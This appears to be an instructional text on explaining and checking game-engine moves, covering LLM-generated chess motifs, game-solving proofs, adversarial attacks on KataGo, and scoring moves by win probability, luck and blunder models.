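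When Press and Golubev asked eight language models for motifs directly, the average scores ranged from 0.031 to 0.173 out of 1. Many motifs just described where particular pieces stood. Their method, BinProp, has the language model build a collection of motifs first. In each of 100 rounds, the model proposes a motif, and the program tests it on 100,000 winning and 100,000 losing positions. For example, "The player to move is ahead in material" is true in 61.5% of the winning positions and 5.5% of the losing ones. The program keeps motifs that are more common in winning positions and don't overlap too much with earlier ones. To explain a move, BinProp picks motifs from the collection that fit the example positions and are good signs of winning in general.

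BinProp raised every model's score, but the best average, 0.296 from Anthropic's Fable 5, was below the roughly 0.35 that a rule answering at random in each position would get. The random rule scores higher because it is right about half the time in every group, while a motif that is true in all the nearby negatives scores zero, however well it does elsewhere. The averages are useful for comparing methods, but averages this low mean that most explanations failed badly on at least one group. Some individual motifs did much better, including one about an advanced bishop attacking a square next to the enemy king, which scored 0.875.

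The test only checks whether an explanation carries over between positions that come from the same starting point, but a student would want to use the idea in other games too. BinProp's large collection of positions helps with this, but a motif can be common in winning positions without causing the win.

### True, faithful and useful

An explanation can be true of the board, faithful to the search or useful to the reader without being all three. In the first three rows below, an MCTS program takes two stones from ten. In the last row, a program takes one stone from six because its network wrongly evaluates the remaining five as a loss for the opponent.

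| Explanation | True of the board? | Faithful to the search? | Useful to a student? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It leaves a multiple of four." | Yes | No | Yes |
| "It had the most visits." | Makes no claim about the board | Yes | No |
| "It leaves an even number." | Yes | No | No |
| "It leaves you a lost position." | No | Yes | No |

The last explanation would mislead a student but help a developer find the fault in the network. An explainer that replaced it with a true statement about the board would hide that fault.

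ACT-Eval tests whether an explanation is true of the board, so it would accept a true reason that had no influence on the move. Rerunning the program without the claimed cause tests whether that cause influenced the move. A weaker check is to compare the text with the evidence given to the language model. *Evaluating the effectiveness of LLMs for explainable deep reinforcement learning* (Belouadah, Ruiz-Rodríguez and colleagues, 2025) uses this weaker check for programs that control simulated machines. It grades the logic of each explanation separately from its agreement with scores for how much each input influenced the action. This can show that the text reports the scores correctly, but if the scores are wrong, an explanation that matches them will be wrong too.

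An explanation's usefulness depends on the reader, and researchers usually measure it by asking people which explanations they prefer. Press and Golubev had 15 titled chess players choose between explanations from BinProp and from direct prompting. The players preferred BinProp's in 59.9% of 232 choices, with a 95% interval of 48.5% to 70.9%, so the result could be due to chance. When two players judged the same pair of explanations, they agreed only 63% of the time.

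Even a clear preference for an explanation can show only that people will read it and feel that they understand it, not that they will play better or notice when the program is wrong. The people who rated the deceptive SameGame explanation never had to make a move based on it. To test whether explanations help in these ways, researchers could give one group of players the engine's move and expected line, and another group the same information with an explanation. Both groups would then choose moves in new positions without help. Some of the engine's recommendations should be deliberately bad, to see whether the explanation helps players reject them or leads players to accept them.

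## Check whether the move is sound

An explanation can be clear and faithful to the search and still describe a losing move, so we need to check the move without relying on the explanation. A move is sound if it keeps the best result available, meaning a won position stays won and a drawn one stays drawn. The table lists four kinds of check, from weakest to strongest.

| Check | What it establishes | What it costs |
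|---|---|---|
| Legality | The rules allow the move | Almost nothing |
| Agreement with a deeper search or a different engine | These searches found nothing wrong with the move | Seconds to hours per move |
| Endgame tablebase | The result with best play by both sides | A quick lookup, but only with few pieces left, and someone must first build and store the table |
| Proof | The result against every possible reply | Nine short lines in the stone game, years of computing in checkers |

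Checking whether a move is legal requires the game record as well as the current board. In chess, castling rights depend on earlier moves, and most Go rule sets have a superko rule, which forbids recreating an earlier board position. The check should also use different code from the program's move generator, because a bug in shared code could let an illegal move through.

Another search can check a move by starting from the position after it, so that all the effort goes into the opponent's replies. A strong reply may refute the move, but the move may still be bad if the search finds none. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2016) points out that chess engines give no guarantee about the best move in most positions. An engine's preference for a different move doesn't prove that the original was a mistake either, because both may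 lead to the same result.

More search usually confirms earlier judgements, but not always. *KataGo 9x9 Opening Books update* (2026) describes a new version of a large collection of evaluated openings for 9x9 Go. Most lines that the program rated as draws in the 2024 version kept that rating, but some other evaluations changed a lot, often for moves that had looked close to a draw.

An endgame tablebase lists the result for every position with at most a certain number of pieces. Programmers build it by working backwards from finished games. Ferguson solved the stone game the same way, so the values for one to eight stones form a tiny tablebase. Anderson and colleagues report that six-piece chess tables were manageable in 2016, while seven-piece tables took more than a hundred terabytes.

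A tablebase can give the wrong result for a move if it doesn't match the rules in force. Under chess's fifty-move rule, a player can claim a draw after fifty moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move, so a tablebase that ignores the rule may list a win where the opponent can claim a draw. Anderson and colleagues found that such rules hardly affected their study of human errors, but the rules could still determine whether a particular move wins.

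### One answer to every reply

A proof that a move wins gives one answer to each reply the opponent could make, then one answer to each of her next replies, and so on until the game ends. For taking two stones from ten, these are the nine lines counted earlier, with the program making the first, third and fifth moves:

| | Her second reply: take 1 | Her second reply: take 2 | Her second reply: take 3 |
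|---|---|---|---|
| **Her first reply: take 1** | 2, 1, 3, 1, 3 | 2, 1, 3, 2, 2 | 2, 1, 3, 3, 1 |
| **Her first reply: take 2** | 2, 2, 2, 1, 3 | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2, 2, 2, 3, 1 |
| **Her first reply: take 3** | 2, 3, 1, 1, 3 | 2, 3, 1, 2, 2 | 2, 3, 1, 3, 1 |

There are 274 complete games from ten stones. Of these, 193 begin with the program taking one or three stones, and the proof can ignore them because the program doesn't play those moves. Another 72 begin with the program taking two but later include a move it would not make under this plan. The other nine are the lines in the table.

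The number of lines grows quickly with the number of stones. A player who leaves her opponent 100 stones wins, but the proof has 3²⁵ lines, or about 850 billion. Most of these lines pass through the same positions, so storing each position once reduces the proof to about a hundred entries.

This shortcut works because the result from a given number of stones doesn't depend on how the game reached that number. In checkers, the result from a position may depend on earlier moves, because repeating a position can lead to a draw. A search that ignores this can wrongly mark a position as drawn.

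### One reply can refute a move

To show that a move loses, we need only one good reply, since the opponent gets to choose it. If the program takes three stones from ten, the opponent takes three and leaves four. This refutes the move only if she wins against every continuation, so we also need the three lines in which the program takes one, two or three stones and she takes the rest. If the program instead takes one stone from ten, she takes one and leaves eight, and the proof that she wins has nine lines. The proof that taking two wins also has nine lines, so we need 21 lines in total to prove that it is the only winning move.

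An unproved refutation can be wrong, like any other move. In chess, a reply that wins a queen may look like a refutation but allow checkmate.

For example, *Checkers Is Solved* (Schaeffer, Burch et al., 2007) had to show that Black couldn't force a win with the opening move 12–16. This required only one White reply that prevented a win. One candidate forced Black to capture, which would have left a single position to examine, but human experts thought that position was winning for Black, and a preliminary analysis supported their view. The proof instead uses a reply that allows Black seven moves, and shows that none of them wins.

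Proving that a position is a draw requires showing that a player can get at least a draw and that she can't do better. After Black opens with 9–13, one reply guarantees White at least a draw. Each of White's other six replies lets Black get at least a draw, so the position is a draw.

### Mark proved positions during the search

A program can build proofs during an ordinary search. MCTS-Solver, which Mark Winands, Yngvi Björnsson and Jahn-Takeshi Saito introduced in 2008, does this in Monte Carlo tree search. It marks positions as proved wins or losses for the player to move, using three rules:

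1. If the game is over, the rules determine the result.
2. If at least one move leads to a proved loss for the opponent, the position is a proved win.
3. If every legal move leads to a proved win for the opponent, the position is a proved loss.

With three stones left, the program marks the position as a win as soon as it tries taking all three, even if earlier simulations took one and lost. It then works backwards from such marks until it proves that eight stones is a loss for the player to move, which proves that taking two from ten wins.

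Unlike a proved result, a high estimated value is an average that the next simulation can lower. Kowalski and colleagues give an example from Breakthrough in which one move averaged 0.73 over 204 visits and another averaged 0.70 over 155. The search had proved that the first move won in two turns, but the second could still have been a win or a loss. Even an unproved average of 0.99 would be weaker evidence than that proof. In long games, proofs usually appear only near the end, because each line of a proof has to reach a finished game or a tablebase.

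Proof-number search looks for a proof directly and tries to find the cheapest one. Each position has a proof number, the smallest number of unresolved positions that would all have to be wins for the program to complete a proof. The search counts an unexamined position as 1 and a proved win as 0, then combines the numbers as follows:

- When the program is to move, it takes the lowest number among its moves, because one winning move is enough.
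- When the opponent is to move, it adds up the numbers for her moves, because each of them needs an answer.

Suppose one chess move gives check and leaves a single legal reply, while another leaves thirty. Before the search examines any replies, the moves have proof numbers of 1 and 30, so the search tries the check first. The check may still turn out to be useless, because the proof number measures how much work remains, not how likely the move is to win. A second number, the disproof number, uses the same rules with the two players swapped to estimate the work needed to show that the program can't win.

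### How researchers solved checkers and Othello

Researchers distinguish three levels of solving a game:

| Level | What we know | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ultra-weakly solved | The result from the starting position, but no strategy for reaching it | Hex on large boards |
| Weakly solved | The result and a strategy for reaching it from the start | Checkers, Othello |
| Strongly solved | The result from every position that can arise | Awari, the stone game |

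Schaeffer and colleagues weakly solved checkers by combining a forward search with an endgame database, built backwards, of all positions with ten or fewer pieces. The forward search used proof-number search to choose which positions to examine. Their engine, Chinook, searched each chosen position for about 15 seconds. If that didn't prove a result, a version of proof-number search that needs less memory searched the position for up to 100 seconds.

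Chinook's evaluations guided this work but aren't part of the finished proof. The program first treated positions with high enough scores as wins and those with low enough scores as losses, which gave it an outline of a proof. It then raised the threshold and repeated the process until the proof no longer relied on estimates. The forward search examined about 10¹⁴ positions, or one for every five million in the game.

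*Othello is Solved* (Takizawa, 2023) combines estimates and proof in a similar way. Takizawa evaluated nearly three million positions with 50 empty squares and chose 2,587 whose predicted results, if correct, would make the starting position a draw. To prove the predictions, he solved about 1.5 billion positions with 36 empty squares, using a modified version of the Othello program Edax. All 2,587 predictions were correct.

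Much of the computing time went to positions where one side already seemed clearly ahead. Takizawa argues that one can't skip these positions and still claim a solution, however large the estimated advantage. Some took unexpectedly long to solve, perhaps because Edax's evaluation function makes systematic errors in positions that rarely occur in real games.

A weak solution can't check every move that people play, as the gaps in Chinook's records showed. Takizawa's player never loses from the starting position, but it may miss a chance to punish a mistake. He proposes the term "semi-strong solving" for always finding the best move after such a mistake. *Semi-Strongly solved* (2024) achieves this for Othello on a six-by-six board, with exact final scores even when the opponent plays arbitrary moves.

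### How to check a computer proof

A proof with billions of steps can contain errors. Schaeffer told the journalist Kenneth Chang that the checkers result was "a computational proof" but "certainly not a formal mathematical proof". His team checked the results for consistency, had some of the calculations independently verified and compared the main lines with human analysis. They found errors only in the human analysis. They also developed a new algorithm to handle repeated positions correctly.

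The stored proof contains only the top of the tree, about ten million positions, because the whole tree would take tens of terabytes. When someone follows a line past the stored part, the program recomputes the rest, which takes about two minutes per search. Checking the complete proof would therefore mean repeating much of the computation.

Takizawa ran most of his calculations on computers whose memory detects and corrects errors, and he published his software and raw results so that others can recalculate any part. Both he and Schaeffer's team argue that a stray error would be very unlikely to change the final result. Their argument is reasonable for random faults, since a wrong value deep in the tree usually doesn't affect the root. It is less convincing for a bug in the rules or the search, which could produce the same error in many positions. To catch such a bug, someone should check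 the positions with a separately written program.

### Trouble beyond the search horizon

A search that stops early can mistake a delay for an escape. Programmers call this the horizon effect. Suppose Black has trapped a white bishop, and White's program looks four moves ahead, counting both sides' moves:

| White's choice | What the search sees | Estimated value | What actually happens |
|---|---|---|---|
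| A quiet move | Black wins the bishop on the fourth move | 0.30 | White loses the bishop |
| A pawn sacrifice | Black takes the pawn, then attacks the bishop | 0.45 | White loses the pawn and then the bishop |

The sacrifice delays the loss of the bishop to the sixth move, so the program chooses it and eventually loses both the bishop and the sacrificed material. The quiescence search may not help, because it starts where the main search stops, with White to move, and may consider only White's captures, not Black's threats.

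A six-move search would find the problem, but if White has a second pawn to sacrifice, that search could make the same mistake two moves later. Agreement between searches of similar depth is therefore little evidence of what happens further on. A better check is to play out the program's expected line and start a new search from the end of it. This would find the lost bishop, though it would still miss trouble in lines the program rejected.

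### Weak programs that beat KataGo

Looking further ahead helps less when the program misjudges the positions it reaches. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, searched for such weaknesses in KataGo by training an attacking program to beat it. The attacker played against a fixed copy of KataGo, learned only from its own moves, and used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

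Their first attacker won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search by getting it to pass too early. After the researchers stopped KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result, the attacker lost all 1,000 games. They then trained a new attacker against this version. It gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captures the ring.

The new attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo searching with 4,096 visits per move, which is enough to play far better than any human. It won 72% of 50 games even when KataGo used ten million visits per move, which would take over an hour on high-end consumer hardware. But the attacker loses to human amateurs. KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning was typically above 0.99 for most of the game, and often fell only one move before it lost the ring.

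The strategy is simple enough for people to learn. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, used it without computer help to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start. A human professional with that advantage would almost never lose.

### Defences and new attacks

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began using positions with these rings to start a small share of its training games. The original attacker then won none of its 50 games against a May 2023 network, even though the network used only 32 visits per move. After further training, the attacker won 47% of its games against the same network at 4,096 visits per move.

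Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this defence and two others. One was to alternate between training the attacker and training KataGo for nine rounds. The other was to replace KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a transformer, which can relate distant points directly. The researchers trained new attackers against each defence:

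| Defence | Attacker's win rate | Defender's visits per move |
|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 network | 65% | 4,096 |
| Ring positions in training, May 2024 network | 56% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% | 65,536 |
| Transformer network | 78% | 65,536 |

The attackers had different amounts of training, so these figures can't be used to rank the defences. *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research institute FAR.AI, adds that the attacker in the first row won only 27% of games at 65,536 visits. More search and better training therefore make attacks harder, but none of the defences prevents them.

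Another attacker exploited a weakness that doesn't involve rings, and won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits. It did this by getting KataGo to give away two stones. KataGo needs to capture a stone back, but the superko rule forbids the recapture. A legality check on the original move would not catch this, because giving away the stones is legal. When a move depends on a later one, we have to check that the later move will be legal too.

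According to KataGo's training site, the project had moved to transformer networks by September 2026 and training was going well. The new networks may still have the weakness, since a ring attack also beat the transformer that Tseng and colleagues trained. Testing them properly would require training new attackers against them, because resistance to old attacks has not reliably predicted resistance to new ones.

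### Why two engines can share an error

Suppose each of two engines approves 1% of bad moves. If their errors are independent, both will approve only 1 bad move in 10,000. If they err on the same positions, both will approve 1 in 100, and the second engine will catch no bad moves that the first one missed.

The ring attack shows that strong Go programs share errors. People have used it to beat KataGo, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai. Wang and colleagues' attacker also won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, without being retrained for either. These rates are low, but the attacker loses to amateurs, so it would normally have almost no chance against either program.

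Tseng and colleagues' transformer learned from its own games, not KataGo's, yet it still lost 2.5% of games to the original attacker at 512 visits. They conclude that convolutional networks aren't the cause of the weakness. They suspect self-play, because a program that plays only copies of itself may never have to learn to handle rings. The cause could also be deep learning more generally.

In ordinary positions, agreement between these engines is still useful. Go players had used KataGo since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited these weaknesses before. But agreement means much less when an opponent deliberately steers the game into positions that the engines misjudge.

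A second check is more useful if it works differently from the first. A tablebase or a completed proof doesn't use the network's judgement. If neither is available, one can search for a refutation of the move, or limit the search to a single fight and play it out until one side captures the stones in dispute. For a ring of stones in Go, a human amateur who knows how to attack such a group may give a better second opinion than another engine trained like KataGo.

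## Score every move of a finished game

To review a whole game, we can record one player's chance of winning at the start and after every move, then look for where it changed. This shows which moves hurt the player who made them, and by how much. These measurements are exact only if the recorded chances are exact, and outside small games and endgames, those chances are an engine's estimates.

### Add up the changes in value

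Call the players A and B, and take every value from A's point of view. V₀ is the value of the starting position, V₁ is the value after the first move, and so on up to Vₙ, the result, which is 1 if A wins, 0.5 for a draw and 0 if she loses. Then

**result = V₀ + (V₁ − V₀) + (V₂ − V₁) + … + (Vₙ − Vₙ₋₁)**

because every value except the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The equation holds for any numbers at all, so a total that matches the result is no evidence that the values along the way are right.

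Perfect values add a restriction. When A is to move, the value of the position is the Q of her best move. She can keep that value by playing the best move or lower it by playing a worse one, but she can't raise it. The fall is her move loss, the value of the best move minus the value of the move she played. In the same way, B can raise A's value by making an error but can never lower it. If L(A) and L(B) are the two players' total losses, then

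**result = V₀ − L(A) + L(B)**

Every change is therefore an error by one side, and even a brilliant move only keeps a value that was already there. The chess site Lichess tells its users the same thing, explaining that a player with a good move available was already in a good position. (In games with dice or hidden cards, luck also changes the value and needs its own term.)

Suppose A and B play the stone game from ten stones, with A moving first:

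| Move | Stones left | A's value before | A's value after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A takes 2 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B takes 1 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A takes 1 | 6 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| B takes 2 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A takes 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B takes 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A's second move leaves six stones when she could have left four, and this loses her the game. The result is 1 − 1 + 0 = 0. B never errs, so his moves all score zero, but for different reasons. His first move couldn't have been an error, because every move from eight stones loses. His second was the only winning move out of three.

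### What a win proves about the winner's moves

*Can Meta-Interpretive Learning outperform Deep Reinforcement Learning of Evaluable Game strategies?* (Hocquette and Muggleton, 2019) uses this accounting to pick out good moves for a learning program to study. The program plays small games such as noughts and crosses against a perfect opponent, so L(B) is 0. By the paper's lemma, the learner's value can then fall during a game but never rise.

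So if the learner wins, every move it made kept the win. If one of its moves had turned a won position into a draw or a loss, the value could never have recovered, and the learner could not have won.

A second theorem, for draws, assumes that the learner already has a reliable strategy for winning and that this strategy yields no win from the starting position. If the game ends in a draw, the starting position was also a draw, since the perfect opponent would have won from a winning position. Every move by both players must then have kept the draw.

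Neither theorem locates the error in a lost game. If the learner loses from a won position, the total loss is 1, but finding the move responsible requires the values of the positions in between. Hocquette and Muggleton measure only the total, which they call minimax regret and define as the value of the starting position minus the result.

Both theorems fail against an opponent who makes mistakes. Suppose A begins from ten stones by taking one, which leaves nine and loses against perfect play. B takes two instead of one, leaving seven, and A takes three and goes on to win. A's first move lost a full point, but B's reply gave it back, so A's minimax regret is 0 despite her error.

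### Why a pawn is a poor unit

Nobody knows the value of most chess positions under perfect play, so reviewers use an engine's estimates. The traditional score is centipawn loss, the engine's evaluation of the best move minus its evaluation of the move played, in hundredths of a pawn. Players often average it over a game.

The trouble is that a pawn matters much more in an even position than in one that is already won. To correct for this, Lichess converts an evaluation of x centipawns into a chance of winning. On a scale from 0 to 1, its formula is

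**V = 1 / (1 + exp(−0.00368208 · x))**

| Evaluation before and after | Centipawn loss | Chance of winning | Loss in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| +50 to −50 | 100 | 54.6% to 45.4% | 9.2 |
| +900 to +800 | 100 | 96.5% to 95.0% | 1.5 |
| 0 to −300 | 300 | 50.0% to 24.9% | 25.1 |
| +900 to +600 | 300 | 96.5% to 90.1% | 6.4 |

The first two moves have the same centipawn loss, but the first hurts the player's chances about six times as much. The fourth loses three times as many centipawns as the first but hurts the player's chances less.

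*Lichess Game Analysis Model* (2022), written by the person who fitted the curve, reports that the data were 75,000 points from games in which both players were rated at least 2300 and had at least eight minutes each. Weaker players convert winning positions less reliably, so the formula overstates what an advantage is worth to them. Grandmasters convert more reliably, and *Expected Score of Grandmasters based on Evaluation* finds that the curve underestimates their chances. It starts from about 4,500 recent games and keeps only those with a player rated over 2500 and a rating gap of less than 50 points.

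Lichess also turns each loss into an accuracy percentage. The 9.2-point loss above gets 66%, and the 1.5-point loss gets 94%. For a whole game, Lichess combines two kinds of average, tuned to match what players expect, so accuracy can't be added up to recover the result. A player's accuracy can also be misleadingly high after a long, one-sided endgame, where few moves change the winning chances, or when the opponent blunders early.

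### Where a mistake becomes a blunder

Lichess calls a move an inaccuracy if it lowers the player's winning chances by at least 0.1, a mistake if by at least 0.2, and a blunder if by at least 0.3. *LLM CHESS* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025), which tests how well language models play, interprets these cutoffs as 10, 20 and 30 percentage points.

The true cutoffs are probably half as large. A forum thread, *What is the difference between blunders, mistakes and inaccuracies in chess mean?*, quotes an older version of the site's code, in which winning chances run from −1 to +1, and *Lichess Game Analysis Model* gives the newer curve on the same scale. A fall of 0.3 on that scale is 15 points of win probability.

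An example in *Blunders, mistakes, and inaccuracies*, a post on the Lichess blog, supports this reading. Black moves a rook, and White's advantage grows from +2.3 to +4.6 pawns. Black loses 14.5 points under the formula. The post gives the move as an example of a mistake, but with cutoffs of 10, 20 and 30 points it would be only an inaccuracy.

| Label | Lichess, as often stated | Lichess, as the code suggests | Chess.com |
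|---|---|---|---|
| Inaccuracy | 10 points | 5 points | 5 points |
| Mistake | 20 points | 10 points | 10 points |
| Blunder | 30 points | 15 points | 20 points |

The Chess.com figures come from its help page *How are moves classified*. Chess.com also uses the player's rating to estimate winning chances, so the same move can get different labels in a beginner's game and a master's.

These differences matter when people compare blunder counts. Kolasani and colleagues report that OpenAI's o4-mini blundered on 4.2% of its moves at medium reasoning effort. If they applied the 30-point cutoff as printed, Lichess would probably have counted more blunders. Publishing the loss itself and treating the label as a summary is safer. Hebbar and colleagues left borderline moves out of their test of chess commentary because the engine's label for them was unreliable.

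### The same move, scored by another search

A move's score can change with the depth of the search. In the earlier example of the trapped bishop, a search four moves deep valued a pawn sacrifice at 0.45 and a quiet move at 0.30, which would give the quiet move a loss of 0.15. Suppose a deeper search shows that the bishop is lost anyway and lowers the sacrifice's value to 0.22. The quiet move's loss is then 0, and the sacrifice's loss is 0.08.

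Engines also use different units. Rein Halbersma's forum post *eval scale in Houdini* quotes Houdini's developers as setting +1.00 to an 80% chance of winning a blitz game against an equal opponent. Another thread, *Which centipawn calculation algorithm is Lichess currently using?*, cites Stockfish's documentation, where +1.00 means about a 50% chance of a win and nearly a 50% chance of a draw, or an expected score of about 0.75. Lichess's formula converts +1.00 to an expected score of 0.59. Much of the gap comes from who is playing, since strong engines rarely waste an extra pawn.

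The same version of an engine can give different results. *Exploring the python-chess module* found that Stockfish 16 on a home computer didn't always match Lichess's Stockfish 16, and that running it twice could give two answers.

When values are estimates, a player's value can also appear to rise on her own move. Suppose the engine estimates A's value at 0.60 and she plays a move it had not rated highly. After the move, the engine searches further along that line and raises its estimate to 0.68. The extra 0.08 corrects the engine's earlier estimate, so it would be wrong to record it as a gain that A created. Ismail (2022), in *Human and Machine Intelligence in n-Person Games with Partial Knowledge*, calls an engine dynamically consistent if its evaluation of a move stays the same after the move is played. He argues that no engine with limited computing power can be dynamically consistent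 in every game.

A fairer way to score A's move is to search it and the engine's first choice separately, to the same depth. If her move scores higher, the engine's choice was wrong and her loss is 0. Losses measured this way no longer add up exactly to the result, and the remainder shows how much the engine revised its evaluations during the game. A reviewer should record the engine's version and settings so someone else can repeat the scoring.

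### Blunders in solved endgames

Endgame tablebases avoid these problems because their values are exact. Anderson and colleagues picked out the positions with six or fewer pieces from about 200 million amateur games on an online chess server and a million tournament games by top players. They counted a move as a blunder if it turned a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss. They left out lost positions, where no move can be a blunder. This left 24.6 million amateur moves and 880,000 by top players.

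Their main finding is that errors depend heavily on the position. They measure its danger by blunder potential, β, the share of legal moves that are blunders. With ten stones in the stone game, for example, two of the three moves lose, so β is 2/3. A simple model fits the data well. It assumes that a player is c times as likely to choose any particular sound move as any particular blunder, which gives

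**blunder rate = β / (c(1 − β) + β)**

The best fit for c is about 15 for the amateurs and 100 for the top players.

| Blunder potential | Amateurs, by the model | Top players, by the model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6.3% | 1.0% |
| 0.9 | 37.5% | 8.3% |

An increase of 0.2 in blunder potential affected the amateurs' error rate more than a difference of 600 rating points did. Players rated 2700 blundered more often at a blunder potential of 0.9 than players rated 1200 did at 0.3.

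Anderson and colleagues then trained a model to predict whether a player would blunder, using equal numbers of blunders and sound moves so that guessing would be right half the time. Features of the position gave 75% accuracy, compared with 55% for the two players' ratings and 53% for the time left on the clock. The player's rating alone gave 62% when they compared moves made in exactly the same position, so the effect of skill is easier to see when the difficulty is equal.

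In a few common positions, however, stronger players blundered more often than weaker ones, and the researchers had no explanation. Players who spent longer on a move also blundered more, probably because they found those moves harder.

These results come from simplified endgames, and the analysis of time covers only games with three minutes a side. They are still a good reason not to compare two players by average loss alone. The player with the lower average may have faced easier positions, perhaps because she steered towards them.

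### Rank players by their moves

Researchers have nevertheless tried to rank players from different eras this way. Matej Guid and Ivan Bratko published *Computer analysis of world chess champions* in 2006, and Ismail lists it among the studies that use engines to measure the quality of moves in pawns. Such rankings share the problem with that unit, and they can favour champions who liked quiet positions. The engine's errors also affect the rankings, because some of a champion's best moves will count against him if he sees further than the engine.

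In *Intrinsic Chess Ratings* (2011), Kenneth Regan and Guy Haworth proposed rating players by the moves they choose instead of their results. Regan's approach first relates an engine's evaluation to the score players actually achieve. A set of University at Buffalo course notes, *CSE702 Fall 2025 Week 3 Tuesday* (2025), does this with more than 100,000 positions from games between players rated about 2000.

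The next step is to model how often a player chooses each available move. University at Buffalo notes from the same course derive a simple version. If p₁ is the probability of the best move, and another move is worse by δ, the other move's probability is

**p = p₁ · exp(−(δ / s)ᶜ)**

Here s measures how well the player notices small differences, and c (unrelated to the c in the blunder model) governs how often she makes large mistakes. If s is 0.10, a player with c = 1 chooses a move that is worse by 0.10 about 37% as often as the best move, and one that is worse by 0.30 about 5% as often. With c = 0.5, the 37% stays the same, but the 5% rises to 18%.

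*CSE702 Week 5B* reports that the usual version of this idea fits chess badly, while one that takes logarithms twice works well with only two main parameters. To turn the fit into a rating, one finds the rating at which players typically choose moves in the same way. This is fairer than average loss because it accounts for the alternatives on each turn. An accurate move counts for more when the tempting alternatives are only slightly worse, and for less when every other move loses a queen. The method still depends on the engine's values, so it can't detect difficulty that those values don't reflect.

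Ismail proposes an alternative that also counts the result. He adds up a player's losses in expected points, with a win worth 1 and a draw 0.5, and calls the total game point loss. The total can exceed 1 because an opponent's mistakes restore expected points that the player can then lose again. In 20 million online games, it averaged 1.97. His Game Intelligence score is the result minus this loss, rescaled so that ordinary players average 100. The figures in the last column below are approximate because they come from reversing his published conversion.

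| World championship games | Game Intelligence | Game point loss | Implied average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsen | 161 | 0.41 | 0.60 |
| Anand | 159 | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| Kasparov | 158 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| Tal | 146 | 1.11 | 0.49 |
| Steinitz | 143 | 1.30 | 0.51 |

Carlsen ranks above Anand because of his results, since their losses are almost the same. Ismail suggests that Carlsen's style draws more mistakes from his opponents. That may be true, but the score can't establish it. With perfect values, the result is V₀ − L(A) + L(B), so subtracting A's loss again gives

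**V₀ − 2L(A) + L(B)**

The score therefore counts a player's own errors twice and credits her with all of her opponent's errors, whether or not she provoked them. Ismail adjusts ordinary players' scores for the strength of their opponents but not the grandmasters' scores, so a champion who faced weaker challengers would rank higher for that reason alone.

In his games between engines, he scores each move by how much it changes the opposing engine's evaluation. The best version of Stockfish has an average game point loss of −0.29, because the weaker engines used to score its moves often rated its position higher after it moved than before. No player can have a negative loss under perfect values, so the figure measures errors in those engines' evaluations.

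### When the opponent can go wrong

Perfect values are the results against an opponent who finds every refutation. In the stone game above, A faced four stones on her last turn and took one. All three of her moves lose to perfect play, so they all have a loss of 0, even though taking one wins most often against an opponent who moves at random. The perfect score therefore doesn't reflect that A made the best practical choice.

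Sometimes the better practical choice has the larger loss. Suppose a chess player can force a draw, or play a move that loses to one difficult reply and wins against everything else. Assuming perfect play, the second move has a loss of 0.50. But if this opponent will find the reply only one time in five, the second move is worth 0.80 to the player, while the draw is worth 0.50. The second move is better whenever the opponent's chance of finding the reply is below one half. Anderson and colleagues mention a milder form, speculative play, in which a player choosing between two drawn positions picks the one that is harder for her opponent.

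An engine's evaluation gives little indication of how hard a position is to play. Barthelemy (2025), in *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans*, estimates this from the gap between the best and second-best moves at each turn of the expected line. If the gap is Δ centipawns, the model gives the chance of finding the best move as

**1 / (1 + exp(−Δ / Δ₀))**

where Δ₀ is 100 for a beginner and 10 for an expert. Suppose a line has eight moves, counting both sides, and the gap is 50 at each. The expert would find all eight about 95% of the time, and the beginner about 2% of the time. An advantage that depends on this line is worth much less to the beginner. The model can exaggerate the difficulty, though. If two moves are equally good, it gives the player only a 50% chance of finding the "best" one, although she can't go wrong between them.

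In *Decisions and Performance Under Bounded Rationality*, Strittmatter, Sunde and Zegners (2020) compare people with an engine of about human strength instead of a perfect player. They collected more than 100,000 moves from professional tournaments and had that engine choose a move in each position. A much stronger engine then judged both choices. Professionals who departed from the weaker engine's choice didn't necessarily play worse. Their departures tended to be improvements when they were behind and worse moves when they were ahead. Faster moves also differed from the engine's choice more often and were better on average, which may be partly because the positions were familiar.

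This is good evidence that disagreeing with an engine isn't an error in itself. It is weaker evidence for practical gambles, because the stronger engine's evaluations were also based on strong replies. A reviewer can score a gamble by recording both its loss against perfect play and its estimated value against the actual opponent. The estimate should use only what the player could have known before the reply, such as how often players with the opponent's rating find similar refutations, so that a blunder isn't counted as a good gamble just because the opponent missed the refutation.

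## Separate decisions from luck

A backgammon player can make the best move on every turn and still lose, because the dice also change her chance of winning. To review such a game, we have to split each change in value between the decision and the dice.

Pan and Schölkopf (2024), in *Skill or Luck?*, derive a way to do this. On each turn, take V for the position the player faces, Q for the move she plays, and V′ for the position after the next roll. Then

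**V′ − V = (Q − V) + (V′ − Q)**

The first term, Q − V, is the advantage of the action. It measures how much better or worse the action is than the play that V assumes. The second term is the effect of chance. When we add up the turns, each V′ cancels against the V of the next turn, as in a game without dice, which leaves

**result = V₀ + effects of actions + effects of chance**

Q averages V′ over the possible rolls, so the effects of chance average to zero. Pan and Schölkopf treat chance as an extra player called nature, and V′ − Q is nature's advantage. In their example, two people buy lottery tickets and one wins. Both tickets had the same expected value, so the difference between the results is all luck.

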